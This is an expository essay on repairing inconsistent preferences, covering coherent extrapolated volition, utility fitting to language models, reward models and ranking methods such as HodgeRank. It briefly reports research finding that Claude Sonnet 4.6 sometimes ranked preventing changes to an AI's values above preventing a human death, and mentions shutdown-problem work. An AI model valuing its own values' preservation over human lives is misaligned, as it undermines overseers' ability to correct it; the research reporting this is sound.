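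Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition generalises this to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky proposed it for humanity as a whole, with an AI system acting where people's extrapolated wishes agree. For a single person, the procedure takes a detailed model of her mind and returns what an improved version of her would want.

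Extrapolation can remove contradictions that a weighted sum would have to balance. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. A model of his mind shows that he actually hates Steve, thinks hatred never justifies killing, and wants to become someone who hates nobody. Without the hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the plan from Fred's volition, however strongly Fred feels about it now.

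Yudkowsky calls the process that computes a volition a "dynamic" and doesn't define it precisely. A formal version would have to specify which facts the person learns, how her reasoning and character change, in what order these changes happen, and when they stop. It would also need a rule for cases where different sequences of changes lead to different answers.

The order in which a person learns things can affect her preferences, even if she ends up with the same information. An ideal reasoner would reach the same beliefs in any order, but what a person learns first can change how she judges what she learns next. Suppose someone will visit a farm and study the economics of farming. If she visits first, her sympathy for the animals makes the economic arguments seem callous, and she becomes a vegetarian. If she studies first, she comes to regard sympathy as a bias, and the visit doesn't move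 her. In both cases she knows more than she does now and has made no factual error. Yudkowsky calls such divergence spread. In his example, the different people Fred might become after years of education would probably design different AI systems.

He doesn't set a fixed stopping point either. He measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. She would readily agree with a result at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible. Distant results should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. If our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason not to destroy all cheesecake, but not a reason to fill people's lives with it. If the results are too unpredictable or contradictory, the system should consult a programmer or shut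 down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky responds to the missing details by saying that the first procedure only needs to be good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer, and that the preferred procedure could then replace the first. This makes the designer's mistakes less permanent but doesn't remove the influence of the starting point. Yudkowsky says that different initial procedures might all lead to essentially the same final one, or each might lead to a different one that would be chosen again if it were used to pick its own replacement.

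Armstrong avoids long extrapolations because people who reflect for a very long time may drift or settle on values more or less at random. But his procedure faces a smaller version of the same problem. In the robot example, a second robot works in the same room, and the first robot initially cares equally about objects that either of them sorts. Halfway through, it cares more about the objects it sorts itself, until it has caught up with the other robot. If there is no relevant meta-preference, the designer has to decide whether the synthesis uses the present preference or the predicted one.

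### Agents that generalise their own values

Richard Ngo and Thane Ruthenis have informally described how an agent might make its own values more coherent. Ngo describes value systematisation, in which the agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who values keeping promises, charging fair prices and being honest with friends might come to value trustworthiness in general. In Ruthenis's account, an agent starts with habits that work in particular contexts, infers which goals those habits serve, and turns those into goals that apply in every context.

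These accounts describe something people seem to do, and they explain how an agent could extend its values to new situations, which a list of comparisons can't. But neither can be run as a repair procedure, because they don't specify how much of its original values an agent should give up for simplicity, or how to choose between equally simple generalisations. For example, a person who helps her family before strangers could generalise this to loyalty, or to helping whoever she can help most effectively. Minimal editing and least squares at least define the error they minimise.

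### Are preferences the right starting point?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI researchers should not treat preferences as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A preference alone, like the diner's switch to steak, doesn't show the reason for it, so it is a poor guide to what the person would choose among new options. To judge whether an action is helpful, one also has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action contributes to it, so values such as helpfulness are more than features one can read off an option.

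They also object that a utility function assumes people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she faces a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better.

A third objection is that the data don't determine a unique utility function. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, but a utility function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits just as well. Simpler functions that add up a reward for each moment are too restrictive, since they can't easily represent something like a desire to keep a promise.

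Armstrong's agenda addresses some of this. Partial preferences come with the mental models behind them, which contain some of the person's reasons and exclude the absurd explanation of the fruit. His utility function also covers the history of the world, so it can include promises. On conflicting values, he replies that preferences are rarely completely opposed and that a weighted sum will find the compromise. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. But the person deciding whether to emigrate has to live in one country or the other, so the weighted sum makes a decision she has not made. Armstrong also argues that utility functions are stable, which is a reason to give one to an AI system but isn't evidence that she has a ranking.

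Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then weighs the values against each other where she can, and finally acts on the resulting preferences, which may be incomplete. This keeps conflicts between her values visible. A repair would take place in the second stage, but they leave open how people carry out that stage.

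They also suggest a way round Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Many apparent errors make sense as good uses of limited time and mental effort, an idea called resource rationality. A system that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer, and would have little reason to infer that someone carefully works out the best option and then picks the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea, but thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Even if it works, their theorem still holds, because behaviour alone can't establish that people are resource-rational.

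More radically, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. This approach would not require a complete utility function for any person. An assistant would still have to interpret a client's conflicting requests, but it could ask her or leave the matter open instead of computing an answer for every possible world.

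### Where the programmes stand

Nobody seems to have applied a procedure from either programme to a real person by 2026. Armstrong looked for an existing machine-learning agent with several slightly contradictory models to use as a test case, but couldn't find a good one. He invented the sorting robot instead and assumed that machine learning would group its preferences correctly.

By 2022 he was working on the narrower problem of how an AI system should extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, which he discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The robot already faced this problem when a purple cube arrived on the belt. Its original preferences didn't determine whether it should ignore the cube, treat it as partly a red cube, or use the spare bins for objects in between.

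Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might abandon coherent extrapolated volition within a year. The idea still describes a goal without specifying the central computation. Some newer work on AI safety avoids the need for a complete utility function. Thornley, for instance, proposes addressing the shutdown problem by training agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they have no preference about how long they keep running.

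## Fitting utilities to language models and to the comparisons that train them

AI researchers regularly fit utilities to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Unlike a person, a language model can answer thousands of comparisons without tiring, and its earlier answers don't affect later ones unless the researcher includes them in the prompt. Developers also fit scores to comparisons between a chatbot's possible answers, then use those scores to train the chatbot. Both procedures turn inconsistent comparisons into one number per option.

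### Measuring a model's utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to compare pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each selected pair ten times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

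They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The means serve as the utility function, and the variances allow for inconsistent answers. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, of which the researchers used 8,965 for the fit. They concentrated on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons and whose estimated utilities were close together. They tested the fit on other pairs, picked at random.

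| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on new pairs that the utilities predict | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers for the more often chosen outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |

Utility functions fitted the preferences of more capable models better. Across models, the correlation between prediction accuracy and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.76. Cycles were also rarer in more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes.

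Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed coherent value systems, some of them disturbing. They calculated from the fitted utilities that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the list of outcomes includes an asteroid devastating the Earth, so many of the random test pairs are easy. A model could predictably rank disasters below gifts and still have no settled view about similar outcomes. The prompts also don't specify the state of the rest of the world. As the paper acknowledges, a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may give little value to the news that it has been.

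### What averaging and forced choices add

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. GPT-4o, for example, always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first, but it had a definite preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow ties. They therefore average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. In support, they show that the utilities predict choices on new pairs much better with averaging.

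A simple position bias would produce the same improvement. Suppose a model adds 2 to the utility of the first option and picks the higher total. It then picks the first option whenever the utilities differ by less than 2, and averaging over both orders turns these pairs into ties. Outcomes with utilities of 0, 1.5 and 3 would produce two ties between neighbours and a preference for the third over the first. The coffee drinker who can't taste small differences in sugar shows the same pattern. So a tie in the averaged data may hide a small preference.

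Averaging is a sensible way to cancel a position bias, but it also removes direct contradictions before anyone measures coherence. The 92% therefore describes preferences that are already partly repaired, while a user who lists the options once gets an answer that includes the bias. Averaging can't explain the whole fit, since utilities fitted to random answers predicted almost nothing.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, study the same problem using a model's internal scores. A language model gives each possible next word a score u and picks word i with probability proportional to exp(u(i)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. For the answers "A" and "B" to a single prompt, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so some set of utilities always fits, and testing coherence requires checking whether the scores stay the same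 when the prompt changes.

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation. The choices were transitive or very nearly so. However, moving an investment within the menu could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These changes mostly preserved the order of the investments and affected choices only when two options were nearly equally good. A repair that uses only the direction of each preference would therefore be fairly safe here, but HodgeRank would be less reliable because it also uses the unstable preference strengths.

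Forcing a choice can also produce a ranking where a model would otherwise express none. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the earlier study.

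It isn't obvious which format is more revealing. Training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives count equally, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model can deny a ranking that its choices imply. One could test whether GPT-4o's neutral answers reflect equal valuation by slightly improving one option. If it also expressed no preference between saving ten people in one country and eleven in another, its neutral answers wouldn't show that it values the lives equally.

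### Changing the task

Mazeika and colleagues found that their utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions into other languages, changed the punctuation and labels, or placed the questions after long software logs. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead varied the task the model was doing when it chose. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task.

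The overall ranking was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

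The figure of 2.47 somewhat overstates the effect, because sampling error alone would make the highest and lowest of five estimates differ. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Still, context has a much larger effect than wording. When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rank countries, paraphrasing the prompt made a significant difference in 10% of tests, and changing the task did so in 37%.

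Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least. This is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only five models, but it suggests that a model can become more coherent within each context without becoming more consistent across contexts. Models also differ in how much context affects other kinds of preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models' choices between sooner and later rewards. Some models' choices shift by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others barely change.

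### One ordering or several

Fitting a separate utility function for each context may not be enough. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, find that a single function can fail even when the context stays the same. They had seven open models compare jokes, potential victims in moral dilemmas, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life.

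If a model has fixed utilities and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each, its choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if it chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, it chooses x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations were larger than sampling error could explain. They remained when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

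The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* can accommodate some violations of this condition because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. An outcome with a slightly higher mean but an enormous variance would beat each of the others only slightly more than half the time, which can break the condition without creating a cycle. But some violations were cycles, which no Thurstonian model can produce because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

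Chawla and colleagues suggest that, for each question, a model picks one of several orderings at random and answers according to it, with some noise. For example, picking equally often from the orderings XYZ, YZX and ZXY would produce the same cycle as the three criteria for flats. This resembles the multiple rationales of Kalai and colleagues, except that chance rather than the menu determines which ordering applies. A fitted mixture of such orderings predicted new choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model did.

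The mixture doesn't explain everything, since one ordering received essentially all the weight in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models also violated the condition when comparing city populations and half-lives, where a conflict of values can't be the cause. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers, for example, took almost five orderings for city populations but only one for half-lives. Some of the extra orderings may therefore represent systematic factual errors.

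A utility function should also help predict what a model does outside the questionnaire, but the evidence that it does is mixed. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models did no better work when success would lead to an outcome they ranked high rather than one they ranked low. A good fit therefore shows that a model's averaged answers to one kind of question are mostly consistent, but not that one stable utility function governs its behaviour.

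### Reward models as an implicit repair

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbot developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. They use these judgements to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Since every answer gets a single number, the scores always form a complete and transitive ordering, even if the judgements contain cycles.

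A Bradley–Terry fit chooses scores that make each answer's expected wins equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has a higher expected share of wins against every opponent. So if judges compare all pairs equally often and the network is flexible enough, the scores rank the answers by their average share of wins, which is the Borda count.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) established this link to the Borda count and showed why it matters when judges have different aims. In one example, the fitted scores give too little weight to the minority of students who care a lot about information on Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States.

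Suppose 75% of students value an answer without this information at 1 and an answer with it at 0.9. The other 25% value them at 0 and 1. On average, the answer with the information is worth 0.925 and the one without it 0.75. But the answer with the information loses 75% of comparisons, so its Bradley–Terry score is lower by log 3, or about 1.1, and the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

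The ranking can also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins an average of 70% of comparisons against its two opponents, and X wins 60%, so Y gets the highest score even though most judges prefer X to Y. If the developers remove Z from the data, X gets the highest score, although no judge has changed her mind about X and Y.

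One response, distributional preference learning, is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that judges disagree for reasons the data don't record, and developers can then favour answers whose lowest plausible scores are still acceptable. The 2023 paper named after the method reports that this made chatbots less vulnerable to prompts designed to get round their safety training. Later methods, which Chawla and colleagues survey, fit separate scores for different types of judge or for individual users. Like a multi-utility representation, these methods preserve the disagreement, but developers still need a rule for weighing the scores to give everyone the same answer.

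### Removing cycles before training

Developers often replace human judges with language models, whose judgements can also be cyclic. Chawla and colleagues cite work showing that these cycles can make the ranking of chatbots depend on which one the judge compares the others with.

One remedy is to repair the judgements before using them. In 2024 Zhengyu Hu and colleagues combined the verdicts of several judges in a weighted preference graph and removed arrows until no cycles were left. They then used the resulting ordering to choose answers for training. They reported that a few small judge models combined this way did better than a single, much larger one. Some of that gain may come from combining the verdicts, which cancels out independent errors even if the cycles remain.

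Removing the cycles also requires deciding which comparisons to discard. In the four-option example, removing the fewest comparisons would teach the chatbot to give answer A, while removing the set with the least total strength would teach it to give answer B. A developer who treats the cycles as noise might accept either repair as an estimate. But tests by Chawla and colleagues suggest that independent noise doesn't explain all the cycles in language models' choices, so such repairs may discard a real pattern.

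### Models that allow cycles

Developers can instead keep the cycles and change the chatbot's training goal. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and returns the probability that a judge prefers the first. The chatbot then learns a policy, meaning a probability for each possible answer, that no other policy beats more than half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists for any finite set of answers.

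In the four-option example, suppose each unit of strength adds ten percentage points to a 50% chance of winning. D then beats A 100% of the time, B and C each beat D 70% of the time, and the other three preferences hold 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the answers B, D, C, A, so a chatbot trained to maximise the model's score always gives B. But another chatbot that always gave A would beat it 60% of the time.

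The unbeatable policy gives B with probability 5/8, A with probability 1/4 and D with probability 1/8. Against a rival that always gives A, it wins 5/8 × 40% + 1/4 × 50% + 1/8 × 100% = 50% of the time, counting identical answers as half a win. It wins half the time against a rival that always gives B or always gives D, and 56% of the time against one that always gives C. It never gives C, because B does at least as well as C against every answer.

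A preference model needs more than one number per answer to represent a cycle. In 2024 Yifan Zhang and colleagues gave each answer several coordinates. In the simplest version, each answer is a point in a plane, and one answer's advantage over another is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle between them, measured clockwise from the first to the second. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 then form a cycle in which each beats the next one clockwise by 0.87. They reported that their model could learn cyclic preferences on which any Bradley–Terry model does no better than guessing, and was more accurate than Bradley–Terry reward models on a standard benchmark.

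Unlike the Borda count, the unbeatable policy doesn't depend on weak alternatives such as Z in the earlier example. X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, so the policy always gives X, whether or not Z is in the data. But it still leaves out the information about grants that some students need, because the answer without that information wins 75% of comparisons. Where there is a cycle, the policy chooses among answers at random, so different users can get different answers. That may be acceptable for jokes but is harder to defend for medical advice.

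## How much the result depends on the procedure

The four-option example shows how far apart the results of different procedures can be. The table also gives the number and total strength of the preferences that each result reverses, not counting ties:

| Procedure | Result | Preferences reversed | Strength reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | A, B, C, D | 1 | 5 |
| Least total strength reversed | B, C, D, A | 2 | 2 |
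| HodgeRank | B, D, C, A | 3 | 4 |
| HodgeRank, ignoring strengths | A and B tied, then C and D tied | 1 | 5 |
| Principal eigenvector | D, B, C, A | 4 | 6 |
| Tropical eigenvector | D, then B and C tied, then A | 4 | 6 |

Three different options come first depending on the procedure, and A is first under some procedures and last under others. The principal eigenvector is calculated from a table of ratios in which each unit of preference strength multiplies the ratio by e, about 2.72. It orders the options D, B, C, A, which reverses four of the six preferences. The opposite ordering, A, C, B, D, would reverse only the other two, which have the same total strength as those four.

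None of these procedures ranks C above B. B and C have the same results against A and D, and B beats C. If the agent were indifferent between B and C, any procedure that ignores the options' names would treat them alike. Such a procedure could therefore rank C above B only if the agent's preference for B over C counted against B.

### Opposite rankings from the same data

Tran (2011), in *Pairwise Ranking*, proves that HodgeRank, the principal eigenvector and the tropical eigenvector can disagree to any extent when there are four or more options. For any two of these methods and any two rankings of the options, some set of pairwise comparisons makes the first method return the first ranking and the second method return the second.

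The proof for HodgeRank and the tropical eigenvector starts from purely cyclic data, on which HodgeRank ties every option but the tropical eigenvector does not. Subtracting HodgeRank's fitted differences from the reported strengths in the four-option example leaves data of this kind. On this remainder, HodgeRank gives all four options a score of 0, while the tropical eigenvector gives D 0.67, C 0.25, B −0.25 and A −0.67.

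The next step adds a weak but consistent set of preferences, such as those of an agent with utilities of 0.15 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 for C and 0 for D. Under both methods, each option's score rises by its utility, apart from a constant. HodgeRank had only ties, so it now returns A, B, C, D. The additions are too small to change the tropical ordering, which remains D, C, B, A. The combined strengths are:

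| Preferred option | Other option | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2.30 |
| A | C | 1.85 |
| B | C | 0.55 |
| B | D | 1.85 |
| C | D | 2.30 |
| D | A | 3.85 |

These are the same six preferences as in the original example, but with different strengths, and HodgeRank and the tropical method rank the options in opposite orders. Changing the small utilities can produce any other HodgeRank ordering, and renaming the options can produce any other tropical ordering.

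The same construction can make the principal eigenvector and HodgeRank disagree, because multiplying all the strengths by a large enough number makes the principal eigenvector's ordering match the tropical one but leaves HodgeRank's unchanged. To make the principal and tropical eigenvectors disagree, Tran starts from a table of ratios for which the tropical method ties every option and the principal eigenvector doesn't, then adds weak consistent preferences in the same way. With only three options, all three methods give the same scores.

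The theorem doesn't show how often such disagreements occur. In the data above, 99.8% of the variation is cyclic, so it is doubtful that any ordering describes the agent. Tran also gives a less contrived table of four options, with ratios between 0.63 and 1.57, that passes Saaty's consistency test. HodgeRank and the principal eigenvector rank its options 3, 4, 1, 2, while the tropical eigenvector ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Tran concludes that the consistency index may be a poor guide to whether methods agree. The cyclic share of the variation in the table's logarithms, about 87%, would have been a better indicator of the disagreement.

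### One family of methods

The three methods are closely related even though they can disagree completely. Tran (2012), in *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank*, raises every ratio in the table to a power k, finds the principal eigenvector, and takes the kth root of each weight. With k = 1 this is Saaty's method. Mathematicians already knew that the result approaches the tropical eigenvector as k grows. Tran proves that it approaches HodgeRank as k shrinks to zero.

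Writing the method in terms of strengths Y and scores s shows why. Apart from a constant, each score satisfies

s(i) = (1/k) × log Σ exp(k × (Y(i,j) + s(j))),

where the sum runs over all options j. Each term Y(i,j) + s(j) is an estimate of i's score from one comparison. When k is close to zero, the formula takes the average of these estimates. When k is very large, it takes the highest one and ignores the rest. In between, higher estimates get more weight.

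Raising k is equivalent to multiplying every strength by the same factor, which amounts to changing the unit of strength. In the four-option example, B comes first if each unit multiplies the preference by less than about 1.11, and D comes first if each unit multiplies it by more. D overtakes B because D beats A by 5, and a larger k gives that comparison more influence. If the strengths are sums of money, the agent's preferences don't determine what ratio a pound represents.

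Tran answers in the earlier paper that the principal eigenvector is meant for ratios, which have no unit. This is a good defence when the agent has said how many times better one option is than another, but it doesn't help an analyst who has only differences and must convert them to ratios.

### Scale, distance and the list of options

HodgeRank's ordering doesn't depend on the unit used to measure strength of preference, but it does depend on the shape of the scale. Replacing every strength in the example by its square root changes the ordering from B, D, C, A to B, A, C, D. Squaring the strengths gives D, B, C, A. Both changes leave the preferences in the same order of strength. As Tran points out, a method can be unaffected by every such change only if it uses only the direction of each preference, and such a method can't justify more than an ordering.

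Even if everyone agrees on how strong the preferences are, the result depends on how one measures distance from them. Minimising the squared errors, the absolute errors or the largest error puts a different option first in each case. niplav accordingly says that the right repair depends on the choice of distance.

How the preferences are represented is settled before both of these choices, and it also affects the result. Dropping the strengths of the preferences turns HodgeRank's ranking of B, D, C, A into two pairs of ties, and a graph of the four Allais lotteries does not show their contradiction at all.

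The result also depends on which options are included. C comes third under HodgeRank, but dropping it moves D ahead of B, with scores of 1 for D, 0.33 for B and −1.33 for A. B had been first partly because it beat C, while D lost to C. The rule that reverses the least total strength still puts B first, followed by D and A. The rule that reverses the fewest preferences now has three equally good answers, because A, B and D form a cycle. If the analyst keeps whichever answer the computer finds first, the order of the options in the input may determine the result.

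Dropping A instead removes every cycle, and all the procedures in the table then rank the remaining options B, C, D. HodgeRank ranked D above C when A was included. If the strengths had been perfectly consistent, removing an option could not have changed the order of the others, because the same scores would still have fitted exactly. An analyst who chooses the options for an agent with cyclic preferences can therefore influence the result without changing any of the agent's comparisons.

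### When the options themselves change

The order of steps matters when an agent has to repair its preferences more than once, for instance because it keeps learning that its options are not what it thought. Someone might value her own survival, then read thought experiments about teleportation and the gradual replacement of the body, and come to doubt that there is a single continuing person. She would probably try to carry the value over to her new understanding instead of giving it up. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this kind of situation an ontological crisis.

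*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proposes a procedure for transferring preferences from old options to new ones. It takes a consistent set of preference strengths over the old options and a table showing how much of each old option corresponds to each new one. It then divides each old preference among the new options in proportion to their shares. If the agent preferred x to y by w, a share p of x became x′, and a share q of y became y′, this adds w × p × q to the preference for x′ over y′. The procedure sums these amounts and applies a repair method such as HodgeRank to make the result consistent.

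In the essay's example, an agent prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, then adopts a better classification:

| Old option | Mammals | Birds | Fish | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Air animals | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Water animals | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The agent's top choice can depend on which procedure the analyst uses. Suppose land beats air by 1, air beats water by 1, and land beats water by 2. After opposing amounts cancel, mammals beat insects by 0.03 and birds by 0.18, insects beat birds by 0.225, and all three beat fish. These preferences contain no cycle, so the rule of fewest reversals keeps the ordering mammals, insects, birds, fish. HodgeRank instead puts insects first, mainly because insects beat fish by 1.305 and mammals beat fish by only 0.99.

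The essay then proves that, with HodgeRank, repairing after every change can give a different result from repairing once at the end. The agent begins with a single preference, for a over b, which we can give a strength of 1. Two changes follow:

1. Option a becomes d, with a share of 0.28. Option b splits into c (0.57) and e (0.43). So d beats c by 0.16 and e by 0.12, and no preference connects c with e.
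2. Option d turns out not to exist. Option c becomes f, with a share of 0.014, and e splits into f (0.34) and g (0.66).

If the agent repairs only at the end, both preferences disappear along with d, and HodgeRank ties f with g. If the agent also repairs after the first change, HodgeRank puts e above c by 0.04, because e lost to d by less than c did. That preference remains when d disappears, and g ends up ahead of f by about 0.0004.

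The agent never had a reason to prefer e to c. Both used to be part of b, and e lost by less only because a smaller share of b became e. The early repair turned this difference in shares into a preference, and the second change then removed the evidence of where the preference came from. The effect is not always tiny. If a had become d completely, and b had split into 0.9 of c and 0.1 of e, the early repair would have put e ahead by 0.8. That entire lead would remain if c then became f and e became g. This is a good reason to keep the original comparisons and repair them only when a decision requires it.

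niplav conjectures that some repair procedure gives the same result either way. A rule that declared all options equal would pass this test trivially, so the interesting question is whether a rule that leaves consistent preferences alone can do so.

The procedure also requires someone to know how the old options correspond to the new ones. De Blanc's method infers the correspondence by comparing two models of the world and matching states that change in similar ways under the same actions. It then assigns the old rewards to the matching states. De Blanc acknowledged that this takes too much computation for large models. Because rewards are attached to states, two histories that visit the same states in a different order get the same total, even if the agent would prefer to reach the good state sooner.

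### When the choice of method matters less

All methods for fitting scores agree when the comparisons are fully consistent. *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* (Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada, 2020) estimates how far the eigenvector and geometric-mean weights can differ for a given level of inconsistency, and compares the estimate with simulations. *Some Notes on the Similarity of Priority Vectors* (Mazurek, Kułakowski and colleagues, 2022) does the same for the rankings, measuring inconsistency by the three items in the table whose pairwise comparisons contradict each other most.

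For complete data, HodgeRank, the principal eigenvector and the tropical eigenvector all keep every preference stronger than c, the largest curl of any triangle. The strength of i over j through a third option differs from the direct strength by at most c. All three methods base the gap between i and j on these direct and indirect strengths, so the fitted gap is within c of the reported one.

For instance, if X beats Y by 3, Y beats Z by 4 and X beats Z by 6, the curl is 1, and every method must rank them X, Y, Z. Minimal editing gives the same order, because preferences that all exceed the largest curl can't form a cycle. In the four-option example, the largest curl is 8, which exceeds every preference in the table, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

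Even a slight contradiction can change the order of two options that are almost equally good. *A Monte Carlo Study of Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) calls it an open challenge to prove that small inconsistency rules out differences in ranking. Because of near-ties, any such proof would need a condition on the gaps between options. In the study's simulations, the geometric mean was more accurate by one measure and the eigenvector by another, so the results did not identify a better method.

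*Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (2022) reports simulations in which the distance between the eigenvector and geometric mean weights grows steadily as inconsistency increases, then levels off. In the same simulations, the geometric mean was a reasonable compromise between the eigenvector weights from asking "how much better" and those from asking "how much worse".

Random errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones. The published version of *HodgeRank Is the Limit of Perron Rank* shows that HodgeRank and the principal eigenvector give the same ranking when the errors are independent and identically distributed, there are many options, and their true scores are far enough apart. This is partly because each HodgeRank score averages an option's comparisons with all the others. With 100 options, the typical error in a score is about a tenth of the error in a single comparison.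 Averaging doesn't remove systematic conflicts, such as the academic's conflict between prestige and pay.

### Can axioms choose the method?

Another way to reduce the arbitrariness is to agree on properties that a method should have. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) proves that three of them single out the geometric-mean ranking, which is HodgeRank applied to ratios:

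- Renaming the options changes nothing except the names.
- Improving an option's result in one comparison helps it against the others.
- If two tables both rank one option above another, so does the table that combines them by geometric means.

The result depends mostly on the third axiom, which the eigenvector method violates. The axiom is attractive if the tables come from one person on different days, or from several people who agree. But it requires combining the tables by geometric means, so supporters of another method could object that it favours the geometric mean from the start.

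Someone might also want a method to keep any ordering that the agent's strict preferences already form. HodgeRank sometimes fails to do this, as it did when X beat Y and Z by 1 each and Y beat Z by 10. Since the three axioms allow only HodgeRank's ranking, no method can satisfy all four requirements. Axioms therefore let people choose between properties instead of procedures. This helps because it is easier to discuss whether preference strengths should be able to overturn a coherent ordering than to discuss eigenvectors, but the agent's comparisons can't be used to decide that question.

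*On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons Inconsistency Reduction Process* (2015) gives a different argument for the geometric mean. It proves that repeatedly making one inconsistent triangle consistent at a time brings the weights closer and closer to the geometric means, and claims that this settles a dispute between the two methods dating from the 1980s. When the comparisons are expressed as strengths, each step subtracts the same amount from all three sides of a triangle. This leaves every option's total unchanged, and HodgeRank's scores depend only on those totals, so the process had to end at the geometric means. The process is useful for explaining HodgeRank to a client who prefers small corrections, but someone who rejects least squares has no reason to accept the individual steps either.

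### Using several results at once

An analyst can avoid choosing a single procedure by running several and reporting every result. If they all rank the same option first, the client can act on it without deciding which procedure is right. If the results differ, the client still needs a way to decide. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* suggests treating the results as ballots and using voting theory to combine them. Tactical voting isn't a concern, because the ballots don't belong to voters with interests of their own.

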